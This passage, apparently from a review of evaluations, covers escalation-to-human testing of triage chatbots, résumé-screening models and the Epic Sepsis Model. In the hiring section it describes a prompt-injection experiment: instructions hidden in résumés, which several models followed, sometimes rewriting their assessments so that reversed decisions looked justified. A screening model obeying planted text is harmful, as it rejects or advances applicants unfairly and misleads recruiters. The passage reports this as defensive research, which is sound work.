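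Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that the answer format can also create or hide failures. In an earlier experiment on their own asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the same pattern, while two Claude models got every answer right in both formats. With the original vignettes, free text made the results worse, so the researchers withdrew their earlier general claim that natural conversation improves performance.

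They also acknowledge that their experiment can't fully separate the effect of scoring from changes in the advice. The models wrote a new response for each format, so a model may have changed its recommendation as well as its wording. Rescoring one set of replies under several rules would isolate the effect of scoring.

The comparison between the six models and ChatGPT Health is also uneven. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their 17% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's result on the same four variants, one miss out of four. But ChatGPT Health answered each variant only once, and one of those four answers was the only correct one it gave across the 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette.

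The chosen variants also left out other people's opinions, which can greatly affect a model's decision. In the earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight variants without an opinion, but in only one of the eight with an opinion. GPT-5.2 did so in all 16. The six models might therefore have missed more emergencies if tested on the full set.

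So a hospital can't tell from either the 52% or the 17% figure how often a chatbot would miss its patients' emergencies. It would learn more from the responses to each vignette, including the exact advice.

Newer models still make similar errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

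### Other people's opinions and the crisis banner

In edge cases in the ChatGPT Health test, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses (32 of 240) when another person's opinion was added, compared with 3.3% (8 of 240) without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of all 40 shifts. Some of the added opinions were alarming rather than reassuring. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable, and the effect in clear cases was not significant. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the recommendations are unstable than that they are harmful.

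The same test included a feature much closer to an escalation trigger. ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, where the user can reach a person. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios of patients with suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective findings. The banner appeared for only 4 of these 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

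One patient had thought of a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results, although those results did not make the patient any safer. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a method than for patients who had.

The dispute over letters and free text hardly affects this finding, because a tester only has to see whether the banner appeared. A different prompt might still change how often it appears. A small test could also easily mislead a deployer, since a tester who tried only the symptoms version of that one case would have seen the banner every time.

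*Large language models for late-life depression* used a stricter standard, scoring whether the chatbot's whole reply to a crisis was complete. ChatGPT met it in 12 of 30 responses, Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

### High confidence in every missed emergency

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran a larger test on psychiatric emergencies, giving 15 chatbots 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four urgency levels similar to those in the ChatGPT Health test. Language models wrote the cases and the patients' messages, and a psychiatrist screened the cases. Each message was supposed to contain every fact needed to choose the right urgency level.

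The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of the 23 errors, and seven chatbots missed none. All the other mistakes were over-triage.

Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same patient, who had eaten too little for five days because of severe panic and could not stay safe without supervision. In their explanations, they gave weight to the fact that the patient had no suicide plan, psychosis or obvious medical collapse. As with asthma, the chatbots often described a serious decline and then discounted it because a more familiar danger sign was missing.

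Each chatbot also had to rate its confidence as low, medium, high or unknown. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6% were "high", including the ratings for all 23 missed emergencies. If a clinic had sent a clinician every case with any other rating, the clinician would have received about 73 cases, none of them a missed emergency.

The ratings were nearly as useless for finding other errors. The chatbots chose the wrong level in 786 trials. Even if every rating below "high" had been given to one of these wrong answers, about 700 of them would still have been rated "high".

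A deployer who plans to use stated confidence as a trigger should therefore check how much the ratings vary before choosing a threshold. If almost every rating is "high", no threshold will be useful. A finer scale might work better, as the 1-to-5 ratings did for several models in the mortgage test by Toles and colleagues.

Asking again would not have helped much either. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected three responses to the same message in 1,400 cases, and all three agreed in 91% of them. Taking the majority answer raised the share of emergencies detected from 94.3% to only 94.9%.

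A trigger based on urgency level would have worked better. The chatbots labelled all 23 missed emergencies C, so sending every C and D case to a clinician would have caught them, provided the clinician looked at the C cases soon enough. Based on the published error counts, this rule would have escalated about 70% of the cases, although only half were urgent or emergencies. The unneeded escalations would have included four-fifths of the patients who needed an appointment within a week.

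The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well, so much of the over-triage came from where each one set its cut-offs. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a rule for relabelling each chatbot's answers, then applied it to new messages about the same patients. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, with no loss in emergency detection. The rule might work less well on new patients. It could also weaken a trigger based on urgency, because changing a C to a B would move any emergency the chatbot had labelled C further from human review.

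Changing the answer format made little difference in this test. When the chatbots gave one sentence of advice without seeing the four definitions, they still recommended emergency care in 96% of emergencies. This may be partly because the language model scoring these sentences had to count the most urgent action, whereas the judges used by Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted the main one. The messages were also unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words.

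The reference labels are open to dispute here as well. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same one agreed only 63% of the time on average. The miss rate was 8.1% for cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians considered emergencies. Microsoft paid for these ratings and employs two of the researchers. It also makes a health chatbot, though not one of the 15 tested.

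### Vignettes from real triage mistakes

In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) based their test cases on mistakes that had really happened. Researchers who invent their own emergencies may choose ones that are too easy or too strange. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. The researchers took 146 reports about healthcare advice and turned 69 into vignettes. They excluded the rest, mainly because the reports lacked detail, but also because some symptoms were too unusual for the national triage guidelines to have caught the problem.

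Seven physicians then played the patients and entered the symptoms into a rule-based symptom checker, which most Swedish regions use alongside their telephone helpline. In the 390 trials the researchers kept, the checker's urgency level was correct 91% of the time and either correct or too high 94% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. The reference labels and the checker's rules were both based on the helpline's guidelines, so the test mostly measured whether the software followed those guidelines. About three-quarters of the trials involved patients who needed immediate care, so a program that sent everyone for immediate care would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. Some of the researchers were from Platform24 Healthcare, a digital-health company.

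The most useful result for a deployer is that all 25 under-triaged trials came from four vignettes. Two described children with excessive thirst or urination, which can be a sign of diabetes. The guidelines call for an assessment within a few hours, but the checker's designers had deliberately allowed 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs. In the other two, the software failed to ask a necessary question because of gaps in its rules. A deployer can trace such errors to particular rules, decide which to accept and repair the rest.

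The researchers discarded 93 of the original 483 trials. In 58 of these, the physician had added a symptom or left one out. One reported sudden weakness in an arm, for example, although the vignette mentioned only pain and swelling. The checker gave suitable advice for what the physicians entered, so it made sense to discard these trials to test the software alone. But if physicians working from a written description make such mistakes, patients will probably make them too, and the 94% does not reflect the effects of those mistakes.

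### Tests that score more than urgency

An urgency score doesn't show whether a chatbot asks enough questions or gives the receiving nurse a useful summary. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) therefore propose SAFE-Triage, a framework that scores both, along with accuracy and consistency. They used it to compare GPT-5.2, given a set of instructions, with a tool that set the urgency using a statistical model. The second tool asked yes-or-no questions, most of them predetermined, and a language model handled the wording.

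On 10,030 emergency cases from hospital records, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 13.1% and the rule-based tool under-triaged 29.8%, even though the researchers had fitted the rule-based tool's statistical model to those same cases. But when they ran 40 vignettes 20 times each, the rule-based tool gave each one the same urgency level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. A buyer who tested only for consistency across repeated runs would have picked the rule-based tool, which under-triaged more cases.

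The communication scores conflicted in a similar way. A standard readability formula favoured the rule-based tool, but clinicians found GPT-5.2 clearer. The clinicians knew which tool they were rating, which may have influenced their scores. They gave both tools some of their lowest marks on whether the tool had asked enough questions.

The hospital records are also a limited test of advice for people at home. Triage nurses set the reference levels after seeing the patients and their vital signs, which the tools never received, so some of the under-triage may reflect missing information. Every patient had been admitted to hospital, and only 43 of the 10,030 were in the two least urgent levels, so the records can't show whether a tool can safely tell someone to stay at home.

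The 40 vignettes included a conversation with a simulated patient. GPT-5.2's patient could say that something was unknown, while the rule-based tool's patient answered "no" about any symptom the record did not mention. Of the latter patient's answers, 78% were negative. If a record did not mention chest pain because no one had asked about it, the patient would have appeared to deny having it.

### What a scripted conversation would add

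Most of these tests score a chatbot's first reply as its final answer. But in 60% of the free-text replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, the urgency depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. The researchers propose a test with a fixed script for the patient's answers, so that chatbots can ask questions and any that ask for the same fact get the same answer.

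For the patient who has symptoms of ketoacidosis but no lab results, the script could say that the patient has a blood sugar reading of 320 and no ketone strips. If the chatbot asks for the readings and then sends the patient to the emergency department, its cautious first reply did no harm beyond a short delay. If it gets the answers and still recommends an appointment the next day, it has clearly missed the emergency. A test that stops after the first reply can't distinguish these two chatbots.

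The script needs an "I don't know" reply for facts it doesn't cover, so that missing information doesn't count as reassurance. Some versions should also have the patient stop replying. A patient who closes the app can still act on "Get seen today, and go to the emergency department if you can't check your ketones", but not on a question about ketones that comes with no advice.

The tester should record a handover to a human, such as the nurse call in Brown's test, separately from the urgency level.

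Scripts could also use cases that other tests have to discard. Ilicki and colleagues dropped five vignettes because the right urgency depended on a missing detail. One described a 26-year-old woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest, whose urgency depended on whether she had trouble breathing at rest or only when active. A tester could write a script for each possibility and give the chatbot the same opening message in both. A chatbot that never asks about her breathing will give the same advice in both scripts, and that advice will be wrong in one of them.

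## Repeat-run and matched-applicant tests in hiring

Hiring has no equivalent of the clinical guidelines that testers can compare with a chatbot's triage advice, and employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done the job. Researchers therefore often test whether hiring software is consistent. They reword an applicant's answer, swap the order of two résumés or change a name, and check whether the decision changes when it shouldn't. If it does, the software has a fault, even if nobody can say which decision was right. Some of these checks can also run after launch to trigger escalation to a human.

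### When rewording changes the decision

Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested a procedure for automated job interviews that acts on a decision only if the applicant's answer contains enough evidence and the decision stays the same after rewording. A language model marks each answer on three criteria as showing positive evidence, negative evidence or too little evidence, so an engineer who never mentions testing is treated differently from one who describes skipping it. The model must quote the answer, and ordinary software checks that the quotation appears there. The applicant advances with verified positive evidence on all three criteria and fails with verified negative evidence on any of them. In every other case the procedure defers.

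Alsayed checked stability using three versions of each answer: standard, conversational and concise. If the versions contain the same information but lead to different decisions, the procedure defers all three. In an early trial without this check, the model advanced one version of an answer to a question about duplicate orders and rejected the other two.

The table shows results on 216 invented answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. The first approach averages three scores and defers to a human when the average is in the middle.

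| Approach | Coverage | Decisions that disagreed with the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 71% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence categories | 93% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Evidence categories and checked quotations | 90% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| All of these checks plus stability | 85% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The stability check deferred 11 more decisions, only one of which had disagreed with its label. In an earlier round with 216 other answers, it deferred 26, of which 11 had disagreed. The check therefore deferred about 2.4 decisions for each disagreement it removed in the earlier round, and 11 in the later one. If every disagreement were a real mistake, the check would have been worthwhile in the later round only if avoiding one mistake was worth more than 11 reviews.

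But the disagreements may not be mistakes, because the labels came from AI, mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers. The labels also seem to include too few deferrals. Alsayed had 72 of the 216 answers written to leave out necessary information, yet only 22 of the 216 were labelled for deferral, so at least 50 of the 72 were labelled "advance" or "do not advance". The experiment provides little evidence about whether the procedure defers when it should.

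An employer would also need a model to write other versions of each answer, since a real applicant gives only one, and rewriting often changes the content. In the final round, only 46 of the 72 sets of three versions passed an AI check for equivalence, and the procedure could apply its stability rule only to those.

### Scores that move while the shortlist stays the same

A decision can also be stable because the software ignores information that matters. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this with 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India. Starting from a résumé that met every requirement, they removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Four models with publicly available weights judged each version 20 times.

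The researchers compared six answer formats. In four, the model saw one résumé at a time and gave a shortlist decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100 or a checklist of qualifications. In the other two, it compared two résumés or ranked four. The table shows how shortlist decisions and scores changed when résumés lacked three required qualifications. The last column gives the score cut-off that best reproduced each model's shortlist decisions.

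| Model | Jobs where it shortlisted the résumé less often | Jobs where the average score fell | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 73 |

The comparison slightly favors the scores because it counts any drop in the average, however small, and chance alone would produce a drop in about half the jobs. Even so, the scores clearly contain information that the shortlist decisions don't. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three requirements, but the model shortlisted both versions in every run, so a tester who only repeated the shortlist question would have found perfect consistency.

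An employer could escalate any résumé that scores within ten points of the cut-off. For MiniMax, that means scores from 43 to 63, so a recruiter would see the weakened résumé but not the original. The same range would be useless for DeepSeek, whose cut-off is 73.

On the checklist, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of removed ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. A system that refers a case to a human only when the model reports a missing requirement would therefore often fail to refer cases it should.

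### Using an order flip as a trigger

When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. The researchers conclude that both models were more likely to choose the weaker résumé in that order, although a model could also declare a tie. When there were four résumés, the strongest did best if it came last.

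Other models show the opposite order effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank four candidates at a time. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place. An employer therefore can't correct for order without measuring the effect in its own system.

The employer can, however, run every comparison in both orders and escalate the pair if the choice changes. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs in which one applicant is clearly better. It picks the better applicant in both orders for 45 pairs, only when that applicant's résumé comes second for another 45, and in neither order for the last 10. If the employer ran each pair once, in random order, the model would get about 32 pairs wrong. With both orders, the employer sends 45 pairs to a recruiter and the model decides the other 55, getting 10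 wrong.

When swapping the order flips the choice, exactly one of the two answers is right, so picking an order at random gives the right answer half the time. By the earlier cost rule, escalating is then cheaper whenever a mistake costs more than two reviews, provided the recruiter gets the pair right. Before relying on this trigger, the employer should also repeat some comparisons in the same order. If the choice changes just as often, the cause is randomness, and swapping the order adds nothing.

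This trigger misses the 10 pairs that the model gets wrong in both orders. Ranking 100 applicants by comparing every pair in both orders also takes 9,900 comparisons, so an employer would probably use the trigger only for applicants near the cut-off.

Swapping the order would also not expose a résumé that contains instructions for the software, because the instructions move with the résumé. Roy and colleagues inserted text into résumés, such as a request to count related experience as enough because somebody would verify the gaps later. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. Warning the model and marking every word of the résumé as the applicant's text greatly reduced this for MiniMax and DeepSeek, but Nemotron kept complying. In all 93 cases where such a request, whether from a résumé or from unauthorized staff, reversed the decision, the model's written assessment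 also gained a new error or contradiction. In one case, a requirement changed from "not met" to "met" along with the decision, so a recruiter who read only that assessment would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Abstaining between equal applicants

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave screening models an explicit option to abstain when choosing between two applicants. They collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write pairs of résumés for them. In some pairs, one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. In others, the two applicants had the same qualifications, worded differently, with different signs of race and gender. The right response was to choose the better applicant in the unequal pairs and abstain in the equal ones.

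The table shows results for software engineering jobs. In the unequal pairs, the remaining cases are those where the model chose the weaker applicant.

| Model | Unequal pairs: chose the better applicant | Unequal pairs: abstained | Equal pairs: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |
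| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |

Gemma was nearly as good as Claude at finding the better applicant, but when two applicants were equally qualified, it picked one most of the time instead of abstaining. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the last column only because it abstained so readily. On real résumés that people had posted to Reddit, it abstained in 57% of the pairs where one applicant was better.

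The results also depend on the job. GPT-5 abstained on 98% of equal pairs for software engineers but 84% for nurses. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models may abstain more reliably.

In unequal pairs, the typical error for most models was to abstain needlessly. Castleman and colleagues consider this the safer failure because a needless review does less harm than an unjustified rejection. That seems right if the recruiter has time for the review. A person may not be needed to choose between equal applicants, since neither choice would be a mistake and the employer could draw lots. But a model that chooses between them for an irrelevant reason is a problem, because the same kind of applicant may lose every time.

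There was some evidence that demographic signals affected the models' choices. The models generally abstained less often when a résumé mentioned something like an award from a professional association for a particular demographic group. In pairs of equally qualified applicants with such signals, they chose white men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 24% on average. They sometimes cited "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Swapping the order of the résumés wouldn't reveal a demographic preference, because the model would choose the same person in both positions.

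### Changing only the name

A matched-applicant test isolates this kind of preference. The tester submits the same profile several times and changes only a marker of group membership, usually the name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) did this for hiring, lending and triage. Each invented profile had six versions, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model saw each version separately, so it couldn't tell that the versions were being compared. In the triage task, the model decided whether to escalate the patient's care, which is different from passing the decision to a human.

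The six scores will differ somewhat even if the name has no effect, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Morla and colleagues show how easily this variation can be mistaken for discrimination. Suppose the random variation in a score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two runs of the same résumé will then differ by about 4.5 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six runs will differ by about 10.1 points, because more runs tend to produce more extreme values. A tester who divides the spread across six names by the difference between two runs will therefore get a ratio of about 2.25 even if there is no discrimination. In an early draft, the researchers mistakenly took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

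A fair test compares the variation across six names with the variation across six runs under the same name. The table gives the ratio of the first to the second for Claude Haiku, the main model, in five set-ups. A ratio of 1 means the six names produce no more variation than six repeated runs would.

| Set-up | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
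| Decide directly, with a longer prompt | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Reason step by step first | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Simulate a debate between two reviewers | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Optionally request more information | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Morla and colleagues predicted that disparities would grow as the set-up became more elaborate, but for Haiku they did not. This was a weak test of the prediction because every set-up was a single request to the model with a different instruction. The debate took place inside one response, and requests for information went unanswered. A real agent that looks up an applicant's employer could still introduce a disparity. The lending and triage ratios are also suspiciously far below 1. Changing a name can't make scores more alike than chance would, so the method may overestimate the noise on those five-point scales.

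A ratio near 1 can hide a small but consistent preference. The researchers therefore also shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked whether average scores differed more between the real groups than between the shuffled ones. Four of the 34 combinations of model, setting and set-up showed a significant difference. All four were in hiring, and they came from Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. In each, profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50% of these profiles and 65% of those with names suggesting Black women. With only five names per group, the researchers can't separate the effect of a group from that of particular names.

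The test was less likely to detect an effect of applicants' names in lending and triage. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested 12 of the benchmark's profiles in each setting under 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. This result is stronger for hiring, where the data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid applications. The lending and triage data were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

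The same experiment shows how a matched-applicant test can fail. When only the four candidates' names differed, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked later what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on sets where the candidates' qualifications also differed, with each group appearing equally often at each level of quality.

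In one part of the experiment, the sample happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, which made Black applicants seem to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Finding little or no name bias in five models doesn't show that a sixth is free of it. Roy and colleagues tested names from five racial and ethnic groups and found no significant differences between groups for three of their models, but found 29 significant differences for Nemotron. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with names suggesting Hispanic men and 85 with names suggesting South Asian women. The paper's introduction describes little or no name bias in any of the models, which understates the differences found for Nemotron.

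### Equal approval rates, unequal escalation

Most matched-applicant tests compare final decisions, which can be equal across groups even if the system refers one group's applications to a human far more often. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. The system decides some immediately, and an underwriter takes five working days to decide the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
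|---|---|---|
| Approved immediately | 550 | 400 |
| Refused immediately | 350 | 200 |
| Escalated | 100 | 400 |
| Approved after escalation | 50 | 200 |
| **Total approved** | **600 (60%)** | **600 (60%)** |
| **Average wait** | **0.5 days** | **2 days** |

A third of the approved applicants in group B had to wait five days, compared with one in twelve in group A, but an audit of approval rates would find no difference between the groups. Some of the applicants who waited may have lost the house they wanted to buy. In hiring, the interview slots might be full by the time a recruiter opens the file, and in triage the patient might get worse while waiting.

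If applicants in one group leave out a document more often, the system should refer more of them to a human, so unequal referral rates aren't always unfair. A matched-applicant test removes this explanation because the files are the same except for the applicant's group. A tester should therefore record how often each version is referred, as well as the final decision.

The closest measure in *AgentFairBench* to handing a case to a human is how often the model asked for more information. In hiring, Haiku did so in 10 of 60 runs with names suggesting Black women (17%), 8 of 60 for Black men, 6 of 60 for white men, and 5 of 60 (8%) for each of the other groups. Morla and colleagues found no significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 17%, a tester would need roughly 240 independent cases per group. The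 60 runs per group were not independent, because they came from only 24 profiles, each run two or three times.

In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees in which several language models played roles such as recruiter and technical lead, producing over 311,000 records. The models could call for further investigation of a candidate, although none followed. With GPT-5.4-mini, committee members called for further investigation of 30.5% of candidates presented as white and British and 35.7% of those presented as Black and British, though the qualifications were the same.

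A career gap had a larger effect. In their private assessments, the GPT committee members flagged gap-related concerns for 94% of candidates with a career gap, compared with 32% of those without one. The two groups' hiring rates differed only slightly, perhaps partly because the committees were lenient. In a later experiment they hired 93% of all candidates, which leaves little room for hiring rates to differ.

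Zhao and colleagues attribute the racial difference in investigations to the committee structure, because the difference nearly disappeared when a single model assessed each candidate. But the single model chose to investigate more than 87% of candidates in each group, which also leaves less room for a difference. A tester should check for this ceiling effect before concluding that a system treats groups equally.

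The problem may be easier to fix than to detect. In the later experiment, a general reminder to avoid bias barely changed the researchers' index of unequal, sceptical investigation, which was 18.4 originally and 18.2 with the reminder. More specific instructions, including one to apply the same standard whenever requesting an investigation, reduced the index to 0.3, and the overall hiring rate fell by about two percentage points. These instructions were tested together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

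### When escalation helps one group more than another

Escalation can also widen an accuracy gap between groups, even if the system refers the same share of each group. Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and makes 100 mistakes in group A (10%) and 150 in group B (15%). The employer then escalates the 200 applicants in each group for whom the software is least confident.

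In group A, the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, so the 200 escalated cases include 80 of its 100 mistakes. The software decides the other 800 cases with 20 mistakes, an error rate of 2.5%. In group B, confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so the 200 escalated cases include only 30 of the 150 mistakes. The software makes the other 120 mistakes in the 800 cases it decides, so its error rate is still 15%. The difference between the two groups' error rates has grown from 5 percentage points to 12.5.

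The overall figures don't show this. Across both groups, the error rate among automated cases falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, so a vendor could truthfully report that escalation made the software more accurate, even though Group B's applicants faced the delays and got none of the benefit.

This could happen if the software learned mostly from group A's résumés, or if group B's applicants describe their experience in ways the software confidently misreads. A stricter threshold for group B wouldn't help in this example. The software's mistakes on that group are spread evenly across all confidence levels, so any threshold leaves the error rate at 15%. The employer would need better information about those applicants, a different trigger for human review, or human review of all of them.

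Even where confidence helps predict correct decisions in both groups, the gap in error rates between them can widen if it predicts better for one group. A tester should therefore plot error against coverage separately for each group. This requires reference labels for both groups, which a name-swapping test doesn't provide. By submitting two résumés that differ only in name, a tester can detect that the software is inconsistent, but not which decision was wrong.

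### What a better résumé does not prove

All of these tests concern documents. Castleman and colleagues call one applicant better only if that person has all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Real choices are rarely so simple. An employer might have to choose between someone who knows a particular database and someone with two more years of experience, and the tests can't show whether the software makes that choice well. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe good results as necessary but not sufficient.

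Even the simple comparisons were not obvious to everyone. Roy and colleagues asked people with expertise in the relevant fields to compare original résumés with edited ones, with the edits highlighted. About 80% of the 186 judgements agreed with the intended order. In the rest, the reviewer either saw no difference or preferred the résumé that was supposed to be weaker.

Applicants who list more qualifications also don't necessarily do better work. Software could prefer every applicant who lists an extra certificate and still pass each of these tests, even if the certificate makes no difference to the job. Records of past hires would only partly show whether such qualifications predict better work, because of the selective-labels problem described earlier.

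## Independent checks of vendor claims

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far, but a buyer usually starts from the vendor's own figures. The vendor chose the cases and wrote the scoring rules behind those figures. The best-documented check of such figures concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to sepsis, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction to infection. Epic Systems includes the model in its electronic health record software, which hundreds of US hospitals use.

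The original model is a statistical formula, not a language model. It scores each patient every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, the case is escalated through an alert to a nurse or doctor, who evaluates the patient. Unlike with lending software, clinicians also look after the patients without an alert and may notice the sepsis themselves.

### The original model at Michigan Medicine

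Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63.

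They also counted what happened at an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The table follows from their published counts.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have needed to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they had re-evaluated patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

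The misses did less harm than the 67% suggests, because 60% of those 1,709 patients got antibiotics in time anyway. The model's benefit lies in the 183 patients whom it flagged and clinicians were slow to treat. They were 7% of all 2,552 sepsis patients, but about 21% of the patients who most needed an alert, the roughly 867 whom clinicians treated late (the 183 plus 40% of the 1,709). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mixes up the two groups when it quotes the researchers as writing that the model found only 7% of the sepsis patients whom a clinician had missed. Clinicians would have had to evaluate 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

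### Why the AUC says little about an alert

Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three patients without it score 7, 3 and 2. There are six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six, so the AUC is 0.83. A threshold of 6 catches one of the two sepsis cases and raises one false alarm.

If all of the sepsis model's scores were halved, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but no patient would reach the alert threshold of 6 and the hospital would get no alerts. A vendor's AUC can therefore be accurate even if the threshold supplied with it is useless. The AUC also doesn't show how many patients staff would have to evaluate, which depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is.

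### Why the two figures differed

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, so bills don't reliably show who had sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those US health agencies use. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given Epic's definition.

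An independent result supports him on that. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cull and colleagues evaluated the same model in 2023 using diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of the range Epic had claimed.

Timing probably mattered more. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. So if a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the model's score. Counting that score as a success would credit the model for the doctor's suspicion.

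Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on about 77,000 adults at the same health system. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives the results:

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
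| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

When the researchers removed all predictions made after clinicians had recognized the sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model, hospital and patients were the same throughout, so the choice of which predictions to count can by itself determine whether a model appears to perform well.

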